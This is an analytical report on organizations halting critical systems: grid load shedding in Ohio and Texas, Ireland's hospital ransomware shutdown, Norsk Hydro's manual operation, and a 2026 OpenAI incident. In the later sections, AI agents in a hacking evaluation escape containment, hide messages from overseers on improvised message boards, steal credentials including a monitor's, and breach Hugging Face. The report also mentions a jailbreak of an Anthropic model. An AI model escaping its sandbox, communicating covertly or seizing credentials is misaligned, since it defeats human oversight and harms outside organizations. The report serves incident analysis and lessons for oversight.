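On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in northern Ohio spread across an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. When one power line fails, its electricity shifts to other lines, which may then overload and fail too. Grid operators can interrupt this sequence by load shedding, deliberately cutting off some customers so that the remaining lines can supply the rest. This shuts down part of the system and harms people who did nothing to cause the problem.

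On August 14, 2003, FirstEnergy, the utility serving the Cleveland and Akron area, lost three major power lines between 3:05 and 3:41 pm after they touched overgrown trees. A fourth failed just before 4:06, and within minutes no one could stop the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand in the area before the fourth line failed could have averted the blackout. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts, about forty times as much.

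FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut off customers' power. Industry rules made them responsible for relieving dangerous overloads, and the company's procedures included load shedding. They did not use this authority, mostly because they did not know there was an emergency.

FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed that afternoon, and its operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. When a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called about a failed line, an operator replied that FirstEnergy had seen no alarms and therefore no problem. The operator of a nuclear plant called three times to report trouble, warning in the last call, "We ain't going to be here much longer". FirstEnergy's operators worked in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten logs and rarely shared such clues.

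At about 3:45 the shift supervisor at FirstEnergy told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system. Nobody at the company declared an emergency in the roughly twenty minutes that were left. At 3:56, staff there still thought the main fault was on American Electric Power's lines.

Even a prompt order to cut power might have failed. FirstEnergy could open few switches remotely, so cutting off most customers meant sending people to do it by hand. It had designed its load-shedding plan for electricity shortages, when operators have time to rotate the cuts between neighbourhoods, and it had no equipment to shed load automatically. The Task Force established that a cut of 1,500 megawatts would have been enough, but it did not establish that these operators could have made one in twenty minutes.

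The regional coordinator, MISO, might have stepped in. It was supposed to oversee FirstEnergy's part of the grid, but FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO the necessary authority. The Task Force thought MISO should have issued instructions anyway. This seems a little harsh, because MISO was working with out-of-date information and FirstEnergy would have had no clear duty to obey.

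There is no sign that anyone at FirstEnergy considered load shedding and rejected it because of the consequences. But the Task Force worried that other operators might, so it recommended protecting those who cut customers off under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation. This protection matters because a successful cut leaves little evidence that it was needed. If FirstEnergy had blacked out part of Cleveland at 3:50 and saved the rest of the grid, its customers would have known only that the company had turned off their power on a hot afternoon.

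After the blackout, NERC, the industry body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, required FirstEnergy to be able to cut 1,500 megawatts of load within ten minutes of an order from its own operator or from MISO. With that ability on the day of the blackout, the operators could have waited until about 3:55, ten minutes after the supervisor's warning, and still cut the load in time.

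### Texas cuts customers off in time

In February 2021 operators in Texas faced a similar choice and did cut customers off. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid that covers most of the state and can import little power from its neighbours. During a severe cold spell, power stations failed faster than ERCOT could replace their output.

When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current drops below its normal 60 cycles per second. If it stays too low for too long, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which makes the shortage worse. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a joint investigation by NERC and the federal energy regulator, describes how close ERCOT came to this in the early hours of 15 February:

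| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:15 am | With reserves below 2,300 megawatts, ERCOT declares an emergency and calls on about 850 megawatts of reductions from customers who had agreed to them in advance |
| 1:07 am | After more than seven minutes of low frequency, ERCOT moves to the second emergency level |
| 1:20 am | ERCOT orders the first cuts to other customers |
| By 2:00 am | Cuts reach 10,500 megawatts, about 15% of the previous evening's peak demand |
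| Shortly after 2:00 am | Frequency is back to normal |

The first power cuts were small, and the grid's frequency kept falling because more power stations were failing. It fell far enough to start a nine-minute timer on the protective equipment at many of the remaining stations. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, potentially blacking out the entire ERCOT grid. ERCOT ordered larger cuts within minutes of each other and brought the frequency back up after a little over four minutes.

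ERCOT waited 65 minutes between declaring the emergency and cutting off customers who had not agreed to it. Earlier or larger cuts would have kept the grid further from collapse. But at 12:15 the operators could not know how many more power stations would fail, and cutting heat to homes in freezing weather could easily have killed people unnecessarily. Trying voluntary reductions first was defensible. Starting with small cuts looks more doubtful, though the danger is much clearer in hindsight.

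The cuts lasted nearly three days and reached 20,000 megawatts at their worst. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the power outages, including hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Ice also brought down power lines, so not all of these deaths resulted from ERCOT's orders.

Better preparation could have reduced the harm. Local utilities were supposed to rotate the outages among customers, but the cuts were too large for this to work well. The utilities had to spare hospitals and other critical customers, and to keep at least a quarter of demand available for automatic cuts in case the frequency fell again. The cuts also interrupted power to some natural gas facilities, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations that the grid badly needed, though nobody knows by how much. Most of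 the gas facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of customers to protect.

### Standing authority to cut supply

ERCOT's operators had standing authority to order power cuts when the grid was in danger. Others had agreed in advance that the operators could give these orders and that utilities would carry them out, so the operators did not need permission from the governor, the utilities or the people about to lose their heating. Colonial's stop-work authority is similar, but a Colonial worker needed only to believe that something was unsafe, while ERCOT's emergency levels depended largely on measurements of reserves and frequency. Measurements make it easier to give an unpopular order, because the operator can point to them afterwards.

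MISO's experience suggests that this authority can matter a lot. In 2003 it had no clear power to give FirstEnergy orders. On 16 February 2021, during the same cold spell, too much power was flowing into MISO's southern region from the north, and neighbouring grids could not help. Twenty minutes after the flow again passed its limit, MISO ordered a 700-megawatt cut, which lasted two hours and 41 minutes. MISO could also see the problem much more clearly than in 2003, so its authority was probably not the only reason it acted.

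Some power grid failures develop too fast for people to respond, so grids use automatic equipment that disconnects customers when the frequency falls to a set level. Planners choose that level and the customers who will lose power in advance.

### How much could they have known?

The four cases differ most in what people could see and do at the time:

| Case | Authority | Information | Means | Reluctance to bear the cost |
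|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claymore and Tartan, 1988 | Uncertain; managers expected an order | Knew of trouble but not its severity | Could stop the oil but not quickly empty the gas pipes | No clear evidence that night |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No guidance on when to disconnect | Saw the positions but not the cause | No procedure or automatic cut-off | No evidence |
| FirstEnergy, 2003 | Held but unused | Alarms failed; staff discounted calls | Few remote switches | No evidence, though operators may fear lawsuits |
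| ERCOT, 2021 | Held and used | Frequency and reserves visible | Worked, but rotation was difficult | Tried voluntary reductions first |

In the three failures, there is no good evidence that anyone understood the danger, had the authority and means to stop, and refused because stopping would be too expensive or disruptive. That should count against the popular explanation that managers put profit before safety, but few people would be likely to admit such a motive to an inquiry. Reluctance can also affect how people interpret unclear evidence. Someone who dreads blacking out a city may be quicker to believe that a neighbour's power lines are at fault, and investigators would see this as a lack of information.

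The warning signs were harder to recognize at the time than they seem in hindsight. Knight's 97 emails look like an obvious warning to anyone who knows which program failed, but staff were used to ignoring such messages. On the day of the Ohio blackout, American Electric Power's staff at one point dismissed accurate readings from a substation as a "fluke". To judge these people fairly, we would need to know how often similar signs appeared on days when nothing went wrong, but the investigators do not report this.

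A fairer test is whether a competent person with only the information available at the time would have stopped. At Knight, such a person would probably have stopped within a few minutes of the market opening, because senior staff could see enormous positions that nobody could explain. The same is true at FirstEnergy from about 3:45, when the supervisor recognized that the system was failing, although by then the company might have been unable to stop. The managers on Claymore and Tartan are harder to judge. They had good reason to stop once they knew that Piper Alpha was in trouble and that they could not reach it, but it is unclear how soon they knew either fact. The crew who started Piper Alpha's spare pump have the best defence, because the only permit they knew about covered a repair to the pump and did not mention the missing valve.

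## How do organizations manage without the system, and what does restarting take?

In the early hours of 14 May 2021, specialists at Ireland's public health service decided to cut off its entire computer network, about two and a half hours after hospitals first reported a problem. The service needed more than four months to restore nearly everything. Colonial and Maersk had also stopped within hours but needed days or weeks to recover.

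People can stop a system without knowing what is wrong with it. To restart it safely after an attack, they have to find out which machines the attackers reached, repair or rebuild them, and bring them back in an order that works. When nothing needs repair, a restart can be quick, as it was after Colonial's precautionary halt at the turn of the year 2000.

### Ireland disconnects its hospitals

The Health Service Executive (HSE) provides Ireland's public health services and has about 130,000 staff, 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. The fullest account of the attack is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review which the HSE's board commissioned. PwC did not verify everything it was told and looked closely at only nine hospitals.

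The attackers got in on 18 March, when an employee opened an infected spreadsheet. They released the Conti ransomware at about 1:00 am on 14 May. Hospitals began reporting trouble at 2:50 am, and at 4:36 staff found encrypted servers in the HSE's data centre. On a call that began at 5:10, network and infrastructure specialists decided to cut every connection within the national health network and between it and the internet. The chief executive told the board at about 6:00. By 10:00 the HSE was switching off all its systems.

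PwC does not name the person who ordered the shutdown, and it found no evidence that anyone had agreed beforehand who had the authority to order it. Some hospital staff complained that the HSE had acted alone, without considering how much their own systems relied on national ones. PwC still judged the shutdown the most practical choice. The network had few internal barriers, so the HSE could not realistically have closed one part and left the rest running.

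It is hard to tell how much the halt added to the damage. HSE managers told PwC that the attackers had encrypted 80% of its IT environment. Forensic investigators found encryption on more than 2,800 servers but only about 3,500 workstations. Those counts are probably too low, because staff had already restored some machines, but they suggest that most workstations were unencrypted when the HSE switched them off. A working computer is of little use when the servers it relies on are encrypted, so the halt probably did the most additional harm at hospitals whose own servers had not been encrypted.

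### Treating patients on paper

Emergency care continued, but 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services that morning. Radiotherapy stopped at all five HSE centres because staff could not open patients' treatment plans. Some hospitals had new scans taken at nearby private clinics so that patients could resume treatment.

Staff wrote out forms for laboratory tests, carried them to the lab and carried the results back, which meant more delays and more chances of a mistake. One hospital could not see its appointments and found out who had one only when patients arrived with their letters. A surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was, although the patient had already had the operation.

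The services that already relied on paper arguably coped best. Four maternity hospitals had moved to electronic records and had planned only for short interruptions. Their staff could start new paper charts but could not look up a patient's history. Paper works reasonably well for new records, but people can't consult earlier ones unless someone printed them before the halt.

PwC could not establish how much the outage harmed patients. Hospitals had a backlog of paper records, and the effects were hard to separate from those of COVID-19 and staff shortages.

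### Deaths in US hospitals

The best evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), a study of ransomware attacks on US hospitals. It links a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. In an earlier working paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay reported that the data covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

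The study focuses on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, because the attack could not have affected which patients the hospital admitted before it. It compares them with patients whom the same hospital had admitted and discharged in the previous five weeks. Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have left, so the researchers measured the difference between the same two groups at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted it from the difference at the attacked hospitals.

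They used two comparison groups. One was similar hospitals in the same state but a different local market, since neighbouring hospitals might have taken in the attacked hospital's patients. The other was hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. The table converts the estimates in Neprash and colleagues' appendix into deaths per 1,000 patients, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors.

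| Comparison group | Extra deaths in hospital per 1,000 patients | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals | 12.7 | 4 to 21 |
| Hospitals attacked later | 14.0 | 5 to 23 |
| Similar hospitals, without the two largest attacks | 11.5 | just below 0 to 23 |
| Hospitals attacked later, without the two largest attacks | 12.6 | 1 to 24 |

About 37 in every 1,000 patients in the sample died in hospital, so the main estimates amount to a rise of 34% to 38%. For a hospital with 200 such patients on the day of an attack, that would mean two or three extra deaths. The number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

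An increase looks likely, but its size is uncertain. The working paper compared the attacked hospitals with a broader set of hospitals in the same state, and its main estimate was only 7.7 extra deaths per 1,000, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.07). It also found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. This may be because some patients who died in hospital would otherwise have died soon after leaving, or because a real increase would be hard to detect in that measure. But the effect was larger in the 31 attacks that news reports linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if losing the systems caused the deaths.

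The study measures the effect of losing hospital systems to an attack, not the effect of a halt that the hospital chooses. Some of these hospitals probably also switched off healthy systems, but the estimates do not separate them. With an hour's notice, a hospital could print medication lists and warn the wards, which might prevent some of the harm. A halt ordered at 5:00 am with no warning, like Ireland's, might be little better for patients than an attack.

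### What came back first

The HSE had no complete list of its applications ranked by importance, so staff had to compile one during the crisis. They started by restoring the directory that controls who can log in, because much else depended on it, and seven clinical applications that the HSE had already listed under a European law on essential services. About a week later, they switched from restoring individual applications to restoring everything that a particular clinical service needed. PwC thought switching earlier would have reduced the effect on patients.

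| Time after the attack | Servers decrypted | Hospital applications restored | Community applications restored | Business applications restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 47% | 48% | 40% | 64% |
| Two months | 94% | 85% | 94% | 79% |
| Three months | 100% | 95% | 98% | 91% |

After a month, a higher percentage of business applications than clinical ones had been restored, perhaps because they were simpler to restore. The percentages count a minor program and the national X-ray system equally, so they are a poor measure of how soon patients noticed an improvement.

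By 21 September, the HSE had recovered 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, puts the time to restore service at 130 days, compared with an average of 70. On 20 May the attackers had published a key to undo the encryption, although the HSE and the government had said they would not pay. PwC expected that without the key, recovery would have taken considerably longer and some data would have been lost permanently, because the attackers had also encrypted some of the backups.

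Staff sometimes reported an application as restored when it did not yet work because something it relied on was still down. Problems with the login directory and another shared system delayed the main patient administration system by more than two weeks. Employees reported more than 38,000 email problems after the attack, over half of them more than two months into the recovery. Hospitals also had to type their paper records into the restored systems and sort out duplicates and errors.

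### Who certifies that a system is safe?

On 24 May, ten days after the attack, the HSE and the security firm it had hired issued a "go-to-green" process. It set conditions for each system to rejoin the network and for each hospital to reconnect to the national network and the internet. The firm and the HSE's technical team both had to approve a system's return. At least once, someone reconnected a suspect system before both had approved it. PwC linked this to staff being unfamiliar with the procedures, which the HSE had to write during the crisis.

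Joint approval makes sense because hospital managers and a security firm are likely to make opposite mistakes. The managers suffer from every extra day offline, so they may accept weak evidence that a system is clean. The firm will be blamed if the malware returns but loses little by waiting, so it may keep a clean system offline too long.

An outside check isn't always conclusive either. PwC describes a hospital that had another company examine its systems instead of waiting for national instructions. The company confirmed that the ransomware had not affected them, and the hospital resumed critical radiotherapy within a week. But elsewhere PwC lists the same hospital among those where investigators found encrypted files. The company may have examined only part of the network, or one of PwC's statements may be wrong. A partial check may still have been enough for radiotherapy, provided everyone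 knew which machines it covered.

Whoever certifies a system needs evidence that the attackers no longer have access to it, that the machine is clean and that its data are intact. Knowing the history of the attack helps establish all three. Investigators found that the intruders first reached the HSE's servers on 7 May. A server backup from April was therefore probably safe to restore, while one from 10 May might have contained the intruders' tools. Until staff knew when the intruders had arrived, they could not tell which backups were likely to be safe.

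Restarting too early can lose more time than it saves. Suppose that restarting a week early has a 10% chance of letting the attackers back in and causing another 130-day outage. The expected loss is 13 days, which is more than the seven days gained. Restarting early is worthwhile only if the chance is below about 5%. Restarting one isolated hospital at a time is safer, because a mistake would then disrupt service at one hospital rather than across the whole country.

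But organizations can't always wait for a complete explanation. The HSE had restored almost everything by September 2021, the date of the security firm's investigation report. The firm had begun installing monitoring software on the first afternoon, which gave staff a better chance of catching the attackers if they returned. Monitoring is a poorer substitute for knowing the cause when the fault lies in the system itself. If Knight Capital had disconnected its faulty trading router and then restarted it without finding the old program, the router would have immediately resumed making unwanted trades.

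### Norsk Hydro goes manual

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, managed better without its computers in some plants than in others. After discovering a ransomware attack on 19 March 2019, Hydro (2019) announced that it had isolated all its plants and was switching to manual operation as far as possible. It reported no safety incidents.

Energy, bauxite and alumina production carried on as normal. The plants that remelt aluminium did too, though with much more manual work. The plants that roll aluminium into sheets, or extrude it by forcing it through a shaped opening, had more trouble. Hydro said several had stopped temporarily because they could not connect to their production systems. Two days later, rolling was mostly back to normal, but extrusion was running at about half its usual capacity, according to Harbor Aluminum's *Hydro's extrusion production down 50% on cyber-attack*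 (2019).

The difference probably had more to do with information than with machinery. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, while an extrusion plant makes shapes to order, so its staff need to know who ordered what. Sometimes Hydro could not ship even the metal it could make by hand. A rival manufacturer told the commodity news service Argus that this was because Hydro lacked customers' order numbers and addresses. That explanation fits how Hydro's staff spent their time, though a competitor may not be the most reliable source.

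BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes one plant where employees asked customers to text their orders or send them to personal email accounts. They printed the orders using old computers from storage, and salespeople in safety gear carried the printouts to the factory floor. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber attack* reports that a long-serving sales manager in Belgium had printed a plant's entire order book just hours before staff identified the attack. Elsewhere, staff took manuals out of filing cabinets and called in retired colleagues.

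Experienced people helped because they knew how to do the work and what information it required. It was also lucky that the printed order book was recent, since the same manager could have done much less with an old one. This evidence doesn't show how much output the staff's experience saved, because Hydro did not compare plants that had more veteran staff with plants that had fewer.

Extrusion recovered gradually. Around 1 April, most of it was running at about 85% of normal output and the unit that makes building systems at about 60%, according to Argus' *Outage at Hydro Norwegian aluminium plant*. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 1* described extrusion as close to normal but with "a lot of workarounds". Meanwhile, Hydro was checking and cleaning every PC and server and rebuilding the encrypted ones from backups. It had less reason to rush that work because the plants could already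 produce most of their usual output.

### Manual skill and what drills can test

An organization can lose a manual skill even if nobody forgets it, because the people who have it retire, as at Colonial, and their replacements never learn it. An internal HSE study that PwC cites found that some staff had never worked with paper records and risked missing information because the layout was unfamiliar. Community staff who still used paper charts adapted quickly. This is evidence that practice matters, but it doesn't show how fast a trained person's skill fades or how often they need to refresh it.

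The HSE held emergency exercises for events such as storms and infectious diseases, but it planned on the assumption that its computers would keep working. When the computers stopped, some hospitals found that they had no printed copy of their continuity plan and no list of people to call, problems that an afternoon's drill could have exposed.

Managers can discuss a scenario around a table to check whether they agree on who decides. But testing whether a nurse can find a drug allergy in a paper chart requires staff to work without the computer, perhaps on one ward at a time. PwC recommended yearly exercises involving several teams, including rehearsals of the manual workarounds.

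Even a realistic drill will miss problems that build up slowly. Suppose a laboratory can process 80% of its normal samples by hand. After a four-hour drill, it is 48 minutes behind and can catch up the same day, but after 30 days it is six days behind. Tiredness builds up too, and HSE managers became worried enough about burnout to send occupational health staff to check on the people running the response.

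Short drills can still help to predict the effects of a long outage if the organization measures how its staff perform. The laboratory could count how many samples its staff process in an hour and how many errors they make, then estimate the backlog after a week or a month. That estimate would probably be too low, since people in a drill are fresh and know the computers will be back by the afternoon.

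## How did OpenAI stop its own models in July 2026?

On Sunday 19 July 2026, OpenAI began shutting down a security test because the AI agents taking it had broken into OpenAI's computers. The next day, the company learned that the agents had also broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen the first signs of trouble nearly eight weeks earlier.

OpenAI was in an easier position than the hospitals and retailers because it controlled the models and few people needed them. A research prototype that only a few staff used caused most of the damage. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers used in a version with more safeguards. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

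The agents got out through weaknesses in an internal service that supplied them with software packages and had its own internet access. Most of what is known about the response comes from OpenAI, chiefly from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report published the same day, 26 August. The research groups METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The early warnings and the final shutdown fall outside those dates.

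### Warnings in May and June

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found these notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of the internet access. OpenAI has not said what the team did next.

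Agents gained administrator access to the package service on Friday 26 June. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation.

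That advice looks worse now than it may have looked then. Models attack software in ExploitGym, so staff could have taken a network scan as a sign that the test was working as intended, especially if they often saw such alerts. OpenAI has not published how often they did. The message board is harder to excuse, because the test didn't require one. Concern about disruption is an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI could have rerun the evaluation later without customers noticing.

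### Back on within two days

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity crashed the package service before staff halted it. On 5 July, staff found an unauthorized user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They opened a security incident, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had found. A rebuilt version was running early on 6 July, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

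Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most a day after the restart. By that afternoon they also had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names.

The repair fixed the weaknesses staff had found but didn't address the models' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research prototype while the original message board was running, and later found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating and unauthorized communication. A model trained this way was likely to look for another way out. The rebuild also wiped the old board from the live service, which may have made the problem look closer to solved than it was.

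OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or understand why the communication mattered. Responders had described the board on 27 June, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. Ohio's grid operators had a similar problem in 2003. OpenAI does not name the person who approved the restart, but that person probably knew that agents had taken over the service, since staff had just revoked the agents' credentials. The takeover alone was a reason to find out why it had happened before running the same test again.

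Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI interrupted its evaluations in early July and repaired the service, but agents were back on the internet almost immediately. An earlier halt would have helped only if staff had used the time to work out why the agents were behaving this way.

### Hugging Face cuts off an unknown intruder

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July, after about two and a half days. These dates come from Hugging Face's own technical timeline, as summarized in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, a count quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The count covers roughly four and a half days from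 9 July, so it includes actions the agents took elsewhere before entering Hugging Face's systems. The agents averaged about 160 actions an hour, though most failed, according to Fortune (2026).

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort through security alerts. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not give the time between detection and the order to cut off access, but it mentions that Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week". This suggests that nobody saw the signals quickly enough that weekend.

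Hugging Face's response to the attack depended on AI. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the records because they looked like an attack. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. This worked, and Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

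Hugging Face could shut the agents out but had no way to stop them, because it did not know whose they were. They belonged to OpenAI, which could have stopped them but did not know what they had done. The agents were still running on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, when the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

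### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

The alert that finally led to a halt came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, which was 5:03 am in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. OpenAI's table of events shows what the agents did in between:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual use of internal credentials |
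| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine outside their test environment |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package service |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |

OpenAI does not say when a person first looked at the alert, so the delay may have come from the alert waiting to be read, from investigation, or from both. Staff had to do some investigating, because the alert was about odd use of credentials and they had to trace it to an evaluation before they knew what to stop.

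Another organization acted faster soon afterwards. On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, noticed unusual data transfers while evaluating an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related evaluations and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. But OpenAI had already made its own incident public, so the institute's staff had a strong reason to suspect the model.

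Stopping the runs did not remove what the agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six sets of programs the agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts. A different internal model had shown the danger of such remnants on 19 July, when it used key material from earlier agent activity to create a new administrator credential, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes.

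On 20 July, OpenAI staff going through the agents' files found Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response. OpenAI then realized, almost by accident, that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison's account of an OpenAI talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

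### Where the time went

| Part of the delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12 May: an agent posts the first note | About 26 May: a team sees the activity | About two weeks |
| Interpretation | About 26 May | 19 July: responders begin stopping the evaluation | Nearly eight weeks |
| Stopping | 19 July | 29 July: OpenAI shuts down the last copy it had identified of the prototype's model family | Ten days |

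On this division, interpretation took more than two-thirds of the time. People saw the behaviour in May, in June and partly again in July, but each time failed to treat it as a reason to stop the models. OpenAI admits behaviour like this does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The July response looks like an ordinary security repair, in which staff found a hole, closed it and restored service.

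The division is less tidy than the table suggests. Detection failed a second time, because nothing alerted staff for eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access on 8 July. Decision time is nearly eight weeks counted from the May sighting, 22 days from the June alert, or five and a half hours from the alert on 19 July. OpenAI's first public statement credited its security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the earlier warnings, so readers would have known only the shortest of these figures (OpenAI, 2026).

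Before July, OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, though the company improved that monitoring with hindsight, during the investigation. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and people who received one on 27 June let the evaluation continue.

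### Locked weights and paused training

By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the prototype's model family was shut down, and had locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But OpenAI says all training and use of the prototype ended on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another, little-used copy from the same family. Staff had to shut down each copy separately, and it seems nobody had a complete list. Ireland's health service had the same difficulty when it tried to restore its applications.

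OpenAI also halted work that had no direct part in the incident. It paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this pause on 18 August without giving start or end dates. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune (2026).

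OpenAI still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold on 26 August. If that run had not begun, OpenAI was postponing it, which is usually easier than halting a run already under way.

The pause was also partly precautionary. Early evidence suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and on 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "critical" level in the company's safety rules. The pause therefore cannot show how long OpenAI would have stopped training over the Hugging Face incident alone.

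### Another halt in September

On Sunday 20 September, soon after OpenAI added the new safeguards, an internal research model in training got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's new rule allows only 30 minutes to rule out a false positive on the most severe alerts, but it is unclear whether this alert was in that category.

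The time taken to detect an escape fell from eleven and a half days in July to a quarter of an hour in September, but stopping the models improved much less. The comparison is rough, because the September escape was simpler. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July had also come at weekends. That may be coincidence, but agents work at all hours, and the people with the authority to stop them may be harder to reach at weekends.

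OpenAI stopped the affected run and later halted all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The wider halt became public on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

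The halt lasted about four weeks. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 23 October the company announced it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had also used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI therefore had a better basis for restarting than it did in July, when staff had mainly closed the routes they already knew about.

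It is unclear who approved the restart. In August, OpenAI described an internal Safety Advisory Group that advises the company's leaders, and a board committee that oversees safety. It did not say who approves a restart, and it listed clearer rules on this among its planned improvements.

### What did stopping cost?

OpenAI reported no effect from the July incident on its products' functions or availability. The halts affected its research, where it reported "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. The company moved staff to security and safety work, and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

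OpenAI had a financial reason to let a doubtful test continue, because it bore most of the cost of stopping while much of the harm from continuing fell on Hugging Face. Nothing published shows that this influenced anyone in June, and the incentive changed once the incident was public and had led to a Senate investigation.

OpenAI avoided the most expensive halt, which would have been withdrawing a model that its customers used every day. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, but customers could still use it in late August. OpenAI argued that the released version had protections that the tested one lacked. It found in an experiment after the incident that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software controls could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. If the protections had not reduced these attempts, OpenAI would have had to consider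 withdrawing the model.

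## What happens when users must give up an AI model they rely on?

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic had to disable its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide, hours after receiving a US government order. The Pentagon had already spent three and a half months phasing out Anthropic's Claude models, which was supposed to take six months and took more than seven. Anthropic's rival OpenAI did not take a model away from its customers in July.

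A developer can switch off a model centrally, while a customer who wants to stop using one has to find everywhere it has deployed the model and replace it. That probably explains most of the difference in speed, but the two cases also differ in how much people depended on the model and whether they believed there was a good reason to stop.

### The evening of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic released both on 9 June. Fable, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer, and went only to a few trusted organizations that used it to protect their own software.

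Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive described the jailbreak to the US Treasury Secretary on 11 June. The government ordered the restriction about a day later.

| Time on 12 June (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable |
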